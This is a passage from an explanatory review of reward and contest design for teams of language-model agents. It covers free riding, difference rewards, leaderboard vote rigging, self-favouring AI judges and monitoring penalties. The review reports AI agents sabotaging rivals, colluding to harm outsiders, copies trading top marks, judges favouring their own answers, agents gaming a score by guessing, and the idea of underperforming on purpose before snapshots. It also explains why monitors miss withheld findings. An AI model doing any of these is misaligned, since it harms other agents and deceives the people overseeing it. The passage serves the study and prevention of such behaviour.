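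### Sharing a reward without dividing it

Splitting pay among the members of a human team weakens each member's incentive to contribute. An organizer of AI agents can avoid this by setting each agent's reward equal to the whole team's output, as the shared reward in the table does. This takes no extra money, because the rewards are only numbers.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested how agents respond when a reward is divided. An agent could either earn 0.35 points by answering its own question or spend points to find out which option was dangerous for its partner. Finding out led to team success, worth one point, which the two agents divided in shares that Malenfant varied. If finding out took 0.10 points, an agent that helped gave up 0.45 points in total. The pair still gained 0.55 points overall, but the helper gained only if its share was above 45%.

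GPT-5.6 Sol followed this arithmetic closely. It never helped when its share was just below the break-even point and always helped when it was just above, and on average it switched within 0.013 of the predicted share. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched near the predicted point. But Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46%. Both models understood the payoffs perfectly, and their explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss but put protecting the partner first. Some frontier models will therefore free ride when their share of the reward is too small, but free riding is not inevitable.

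Giving every agent the full reward makes helping worthwhile, but a learning agent can't tell from that reward which of its actions helped. An idle agent gets a high reward whenever its teammates do well, so training may reinforce its idleness. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on others, as a persistent problem in training agents together.

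Suppose 100 agents each produce an amount that varies randomly from round to round, with a standard deviation of 3 units. The standard deviation of the team's total is then 30 units. An agent that works harder and adds one unit has to detect that effect among random swings thirty times as large. If it could see its own contribution separately, the swings would be only three times as large, and it would need about a hundredth as many rounds to detect the effect.

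### The difference reward

The last row of the table is a *difference reward*, which compares the team's actual output with what it would have been without the agent:

difference reward = team output − team output without the agent

Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001) studies a general form of this rule, in which the organizer replaces the agent's action with a fixed one, such as doing nothing. The paper calls it the "Wonderful Life Utility" after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

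The amount subtracted doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises or lowers the team's output changes the agent's difference reward by the same amount. Sabotage lowers A's reward by five units under both the shared reward and the difference reward. But the difference reward removes much of the variation that other agents cause, so an idle agent gets no credit for its teammates' good work. Wolpert and Tumer compared the shared reward to stock options, which work better in small companies because employees of large ones can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

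In early tests, difference rewards did much better than shared rewards. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents each place one item in a bin. The goal was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with difference rewards used 3.3 bins on average, while agents with a shared reward used 7.8.

Ben-Gal and Tong tested the idea on language models. Several agents answered the same mathematics question, and a program called a router chose one answer to submit for grading. A winner-take-all rule would give the reward only to the agent whose answer the router chose. Suppose the router picks agent A's answer 80% of the time and agent B's 20%. The table shows A's average reward, where a correct submission is worth 1.

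| Correct answers | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | A's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only A's | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only B's | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both answers are correct, the system would do just as well without A, but winner-take-all still gives A 0.8 for displacing B. When only B is right, A usually keeps the correct answer from being chosen, and winner-take-all doesn't penalize A for that. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that winner-take-all distorts training by exactly the reward an agent takes from its competitors. In eight small simulated systems, winner-take-all always ended with worse results than a shared reward.

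They then trained teams of nine agents based on Llama 3.2 3B. Within each team, matched copies learned from different rewards. The copy trained on its estimated contribution was more accurate than the one trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, four of the ten copies with the shared reward became clearly worse than the untrained model, while none of those with the contribution reward did. In an earlier experiment with teams of three, neither reward had a clear advantage, which fits the theory that a shared reward gets noisier as the team grows.

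The nine-agent test shows that difference rewards can help agents learn in larger teams, but it doesn't test sabotage. The agents couldn't affect one another's answers, and the router chose at random, so no agent could improve its chance of selection. Under those conditions the winner-take-all rule should do no harm, and the contribution reward's lead over it was small enough to be due to chance.

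### Estimating a team without one of its members

To calculate an agent's difference reward, the organizer has to know what the team would have produced without that agent. The organizer can find this out directly by running the task again without each member, but a team of 50 would need 50 extra runs for every real one. Some teams can't function without a particular member, such as the planner.

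Estimates of an agent's contribution based on ordinary training data can be noisier than the shared reward they replace. Ben-Gal and Tong found that agent A's exact contribution would have given a training signal with about a third of the shared reward's noise. Their estimate of it had almost twice as much noise as the shared reward early in training and 15 times as much later on. By then the router strongly favored some agents, so it rarely submitted the others' answers, and each of those few grades had to represent many missing ones. A modified estimate was less noisy than the shared reward, but dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, made it noisier again.

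A careless estimate can also bring back the incentive for sabotage. In the example with four rewards, the team would produce 10 units without A, because B would have done its work undisturbed. Suppose the organizer instead deletes A's output from the record of what happened. After the sabotage, only B's 6 units remain, so A's measured contribution is 15 − 6, or 9. Sabotage then lowers that measure by only one unit instead of five.

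Suppose A breaks B's tools and later repairs them, losing one unit of its own output in total. The team produces 19 units. If the organizer estimates output without A by removing the repair but leaving the damage, B produces only 6, and A's contribution appears to be 13 instead of the 10 it would get for honest work. The correct comparison removes everything A did, including the damage, and gives A only 9. Ben-Gal and Tong's proof depends on the same condition, that the agent's own output must not influence the amount subtracted.

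An agent's contribution also depends on who else is in the team. If two agents know the same fact, removing either one makes no difference, although the team needs one of them. If a task needs both a planner and a programmer, removing either one loses the whole result, so their contributions add up to twice the output. An employer would have trouble paying wages on this basis, but an organizer of AI agents doesn't need the rewards to add up to the output.

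Assigning credit gets harder when a lead agent creates helpers and hands out the work, because the organizer has to judge whether creating a helper was worthwhile as well as how good the helper's work was. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies eight levels at which an organizer can assign credit, from the whole team down to fragments of words. Few methods assign credit to the lead agent's decisions or to individual messages.

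### Gaming the team's score

Shared and difference rewards both depend on how the organizer measures the team's output. Malenfant used an automatic method to optimize the prompts of agents based on Muse Spark 1.1 for the game's overall score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of agents that checked for danger fell from 51% to 0.3%. The option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one, and the agents had learned to avoid it without checking. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

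These agents sabotaged no one, but a score that doesn't distinguish checking from guessing also wouldn't detect an agent that stopped its partner from checking. Malenfant's remedy uses pairs of situations that look identical but hide different dangers, so guessing can't work in both. It then replays each situation with and without the check and gives the agent a difference reward for that one action, based on what the check added. Agents with prompts developed this way kept checking when the pattern changed, although the smaller models often failed to use the information they received.

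### Teams and outsiders

A shared reward covers only the agents whose output the organizer counts. Suppose A and B share a reward, C works for someone else, and each produces 10 units. A can give up one unit of its own output to destroy four of C's. If the reward is A's and B's combined output, sabotage lowers it from 20 to 19, so A has no incentive to sabotage C. If the reward is their combined lead over C, sabotage raises it from 10 to 13. If the reward is the total output of all three, sabotage lowers it from 30 to 25.

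Competition between teams may still appeal to an organizer who wants agents to cooperate, because *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that pressure from rival groups led agents to cooperate more within their own group. That cooperation could harm outsiders. In a four-agent game from *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, two agents began to collude, and the average score of the other two dropped from 5.54 to 0.32. The colluders' own scores didn't rise. The colluders had secret tools rather than a shared reward, so the experiment shows how much damage an alliance can do but not whether a shared reward would create one.

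Agents trained to cooperate can also be easy to exploit. When Piche and colleagues paired an agent trained on the sum of both players' points with a greedy one, the cooperative agent averaged 17.5 points and the greedy one 50.6. The researchers therefore tried Advantage Alignment, a method that adds a second term to each agent's training signal. This term favors actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done well, and actions that hurt the other player when the agent has done badly.

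The resulting agents averaged 41.6 points with one another, less than the fully cooperative pairs. They lost to greedy agents by only 26.2 to 30.0. An agent trained to exploit them learned to cooperate instead. But the method has so far worked only in two-player games with one family of models, and two of the eight training runs there still produced greedy agents. It also relies on retaliation, so in a larger group an agent would have to know which of the others had harmed it.

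## Do anonymity, outside entrants and separate judges work for AI agents?

Some organizers cannot change the reward, because the prize is a contract or a place on a public ranking, or because somebody else trained the agents. They can still decide what the agents know about one another, whom they compete with and who judges them.

### Recognizing a rival by its writing

Anonymity protects the strongest contestant only if rivals cannot identify it. Hiding an AI agent's name is easy, and Ma and colleagues did so in their debates by giving each agent a neutral label such as "Agent A". But an agent that argues or answers questions in words may still reveal which model it runs on.

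*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could name the model that wrote a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon did so for about 98%, but GPT-6.1 Sol for only 59%. To explain their answers, the models cited habits of style, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's strings of adjectives.

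Models were much worse at recognizing texts from outside the three big companies, and even Fable 5.2 was right about only 35% of them. They also rarely identified the exact version. Fable 5.2 named the right model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and tended to name an older model from the same company.

This ability has grown quickly. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), models picked the right model family from a list 33.8% of the time for models released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% of the time for newer ones. A contestant can also use a classifier trained for the purpose. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites one that identified which of five chat systems wrote a text 97.1% of the time, and 88.9% of the time after the researchers had shuffled the words.

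Anonymity therefore hides little when the contestants come from different leading companies, though it hides more when they are models of the same family. Most attribution mistakes in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) occurred between such models. But even without names, an agent can see which proposal is best if it can read them all, as in the debates. An organizer who wants to protect the leader has to hide the work as well, or restrict agents to short messages in a fixed format. None of these studies tested whether agents use what they recognize to decide whom to sabotage.

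People seem to be worse than the models at naming which model wrote a text. In *Can Humans Tell?* by Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably tell AI-written news from human-written news. Practice helps, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025). Participants in both studies only had to say whether a person or an AI had written the text, which is easier than naming the model.

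AI can also identify anonymous human contestants. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020, none of which had ever been public. Rewriting a text with AI only partly hid its human author's identity. A researcher whose paper gets a harsh review may soon be able to find out who wrote it, which could deter unfair scores but also invite retaliation.

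### Votes on anonymous models

Public rankings of AI models can be sabotaged when anonymity fails. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site uses these votes to rank the models. But a company with a model in the ranking could vote, or pay others to. Each vote for one model lowers the other's score, so a dishonest vote can sabotage a competitor.

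*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that simple counts of the words in an answer could identify a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers simulated attacks using 1.7 million real votes. Pushing the top model down one place took 557 dishonest votes, and lifting the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127. Chatbot Arena, which helped develop the defenses, knew of no actual attempts at the time.

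Close rankings are fragile even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the order at the top.

Anonymity helps when it keeps attackers from identifying the models. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), two simple strategies stopped working when the attacker could not identify the models in half of the comparisons, although a more elaborate strategy was less affected.

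The other defenses make dishonest voting harder. An attacker has to wait for the target model to appear, so the 3,127 votes above required about 206,000 questions. If the site requires a login and allows 100 questions per account, the attacker needs 2,060 accounts. The site can also look for voters whose choices differ from the usual pattern. In simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but it missed those who followed the published ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed those attackers too, but it also misinforms everyone else.

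Another approach, proposed in Khosravi and Huo's *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), is to publish how many corrupted votes each claim in a ranking can withstand. If one model wins 6,000 of its 10,000 comparisons with another, an attacker must add 2,000 forged votes or flip 1,000 existing ones to bring them level. The certified number is somewhat lower, because the lead could be partly luck. On 1.8 million real votes, rankings between clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when the method had to cover all pairs at once, it could not certify that GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A contest among a dozen agents with a few votes each would have almost no such protection.

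### Opponents that nobody can reach

Chen argued that outside candidates reduce sabotage because insiders cannot harm them. An organizer of AI agents can create an outsider by saving a copy of a model and never training it again. Adding such frozen opponents to a contest helps, but it may take several. Suppose two learning agents compete with equally able frozen ones for a single prize, and each learning agent can give up one unit of its own output to destroy four of the other's. A unit taken from one of n − 1 equal rivals is still worth only 1/(n − 1) of a unit of effort, so for small changes sabotage pays as long as

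4/(n − 1) > 1

A learning agent gains from sabotage when there are up to four contestants, but not when there are six (two learning agents and four frozen opponents). If sabotage takes nothing away from the agent's own work, the agent gains from it however many frozen opponents there are, because the other learning agent is still a rival.

Keeping the learning agents apart and letting each compete only against frozen opponents is safer. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) does this by scoring language models on how often they beat game-playing agents trained beforehand. The language models never play each other, so one has no opportunity to spoil another's game. The score works like absolute pay, with the frozen opponents as the fixed standard.

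Freezing a model stops its training but doesn't protect the files it is working on, so an agent that can reach a frozen opponent's folder can sabotage that opponent just as it could a live one. Where the task allows, the organizer should run the frozen model separately and compare the two results afterwards.

The organizer also has to be the one who chooses the outside entrants, because a developer could enter a model that improves its own model's rank. Suppose model B beats model A in 60% of their comparisons, and the ranking uses each model's average win rate. B leads by 60% to 40%. Now A's developer enters a third model, which loses to A 80% of the time and to B 50% of the time. A's average rises to 60% and B's falls to 55%, so A takes the lead although neither model has changed.

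*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested this tactic on about 100,000 votes from a public ranking of 55 models. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen model lifted one contestant from 19th place to fourth, although most contestants gained far less. A formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight but raised the average gain from 2.74 places to 2.81. The paper also suggests a simpler measure, refusing to accept many similar entries at once.

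### When a fixed standard goes out of date

Once learning agents improve enough to beat a frozen opponent every time, their results against it no longer distinguish good agents from better ones. If the learning agents also compete with one another, they are again each other's only serious rivals, and sabotage becomes useful again.

An outdated opponent is also poor for training. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) reports that an opponent that is too strong can disrupt learning, while one that is too weak gives little useful feedback. It found that the most effective opponent was the learning model itself. However, training two live copies against each other brings back the risk that each learns to sabotage the other.

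Replacing the frozen opponent from time to time is a compromise. The game-playing agents in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* trained for a million steps. The researchers saved a version every 250,000 steps and randomly chose a saved version as the opponent for each new game. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) alternates between training a role that writes texts and a role that detects false statements in them, keeping each frozen while the other trains. In principle, an agent could gain by performing badly just before the organizer saves its next opponent, much as workers may hold back when this year's output sets next year's target. But it would have to plan across rounds of training.

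Fixed sets of test questions also become outdated, partly because the questions end up in developers' training data. Khosravi and Huo examined five benchmarks for leading models. When they considered all pairs of models at once, they could not certify which of the top two was better on any benchmark. An outdated test would produce this result, but so would a short test or two equally good models.

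### Judges that favor their own answers

A judge outside the contest has no prize to win, and a fair judge made the agents less hostile in Ma and colleagues' debates. But an AI judge may still favour some contestants, particularly if it is a contestant itself or closely related to one.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown without names and in random order. A model may deserve the high rank it gives its own answer, so Ansari and colleagues compared that rank with the average rank the other seven judges gave the same answer. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages.

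| Model | Places by which it ranked its own answer above the others' verdict | Average rank, all eight judges | Average rank without its own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 3.37 | 3.65 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 4.30 | 4.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 4.39 | 4.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 4.62 | 4.71 |
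| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 6.52 | 6.61 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 6.99 | 7.03 |

All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Excluding the models' votes for themselves would move Claude Sonnet 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in the final order. But this would fix only part of the problem, because a judge that moves its own answer up three places also moves its rivals down three places in total, and those lower ranks would still count.

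Anonymity had little effect on the judges' favoritism toward their own answers. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, the favoritism shrank by 0.09 places. They had not yet finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so a judge may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the other seven judges were wrong.

An AI judge can also favor answers from other models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four older families of freely available models without letting any judge score its own answers. Judges still gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. Familiarity seems to explain much of this. The judges found their own family's answers easier to predict, word by word, and adjusting for that reduced the effect by 61%. The judges' sensitivity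 to answer order was at least as serious a problem. They changed their verdict 55% of the time when Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers.

Some apparent favoritism may be confusion, because a model that cannot solve a problem is also likely to be a poor judge of answers to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore compared how often a judge preferred its own inferior answer with how often it preferred an equally inferior answer by another model. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers 39.1% of its support, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. With this comparison, about half of the earlier findings they re-examined were no longer statistically significant. Their tests used older models, and the larger Qwen models in the same test as Llama kept more of their bias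 than the smallest ones.

Other results are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favored their own families, while a Qwen judge was harder on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong favoritism among its judges. Organizers should therefore measure each judge's bias on the task at hand rather than assume a standard correction will work.

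### Is a copy of a contestant a separate judge?

A judge that is a copy of a contestant has no reason to mark down rivals on purpose if it earns nothing when the contestant wins. But it has the same stylistic habits as the contestant and is likely to make the same mistakes, so its judgment adds little for an organizer who needs to know which answer is right.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make AI judges fairer by disguising the judges' own answers. They used reading questions with known correct answers and looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. Replacing just two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognize it and less likely to prefer it. But when they had the judge rewrite the competitor's answer, so that both answers had the judge's style, the bias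 increased. With no difference in style left, the judges seem to have chosen the wrong answer because they agreed with it.

Disguising answers can therefore weaken a judge's preference for familiar style, but it doesn't help when the judge and contestant make the same mistake. If a program can check the answer, for example by running code, the organizer can avoid the problem by not using an AI judge. Otherwise, Ansari and colleagues recommend judges from several model families. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a balanced panel's make-up altered 18.5% of the results. But when every leading company has a model in the contest, the organizer may have to choose between capable judges related to a contestant and less capable judges that are unrelated.

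Under a partition rule, two groups score only each other. Copies of a model that share interests can defeat this rule by trading top marks, just as friends can. Suppose six equally good agents compete in two groups of three, with one prize per group and one copy of the same model in each group. Under honest scoring, each copy has a one-in-three chance of winning, so together they can expect two-thirds of a prize. But if each copy gives the other a 10 and the other's two rivals a zero, while the remaining judges give everyone a 7, each copy averages 8 and its rivals about 4.7, so the copies win both prizes.

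The organizer can put all copies of a model in the same group so that they never score one another. In this example, the two copies would then compete for a single prize. In training, the organizer can also reward each copy only for its own result, so that favoring another copy brings no reward on average. If all copies share one reward for their combined wins, training will reinforce the favoritism.

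Keeping related agents together requires knowing which ones are related, and company names are an unreliable guide. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the three best detectors attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two models from Chinese companies, to Claude. This fits Anthropic's reports that other developers had trained models on Claude's answers. A Claude judge might also favor such models, though Desai and colleagues did not test this.

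### What a complete record leaves out

Penalties look more promising for AI agents than for employees, because an organizer who runs the agents can record every message they send and every file they change. But a record of an act doesn't show whether it was harmful.

Fleisig and colleagues describe how a model's supporters can raise its ranking while always voting for the better answer, by asking questions only in a language the model handles unusually well. In a simulation, extra comparisons in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. Checking individual votes would not reveal the problem, because only the choice of questions is unfair. Fleisig and colleagues propose sorting questions into groups and giving each group equal weight, which would limit the damage without requiring proof of anyone's intentions.

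Withholding information is just as hard to punish, since the record contains only the absence of a message. Suppose sabotage raises an agent's expected reward by 0.1. If a monitor flags 90% of deliberate file deletions and 1% of honest file changes, a penalty just above 0.11 is enough, because

penalty × (0.90 − 0.01) > 0.1

If the same monitor flags only 2% of cases where an agent deliberately withholds a finding, and 1% of those where it has nothing to report, the penalty has to exceed 10 to deter withholding. An honest agent would then lose an average of at least 0.1 to false alarms each time it stayed silent, which is as much as the sabotage was worth.
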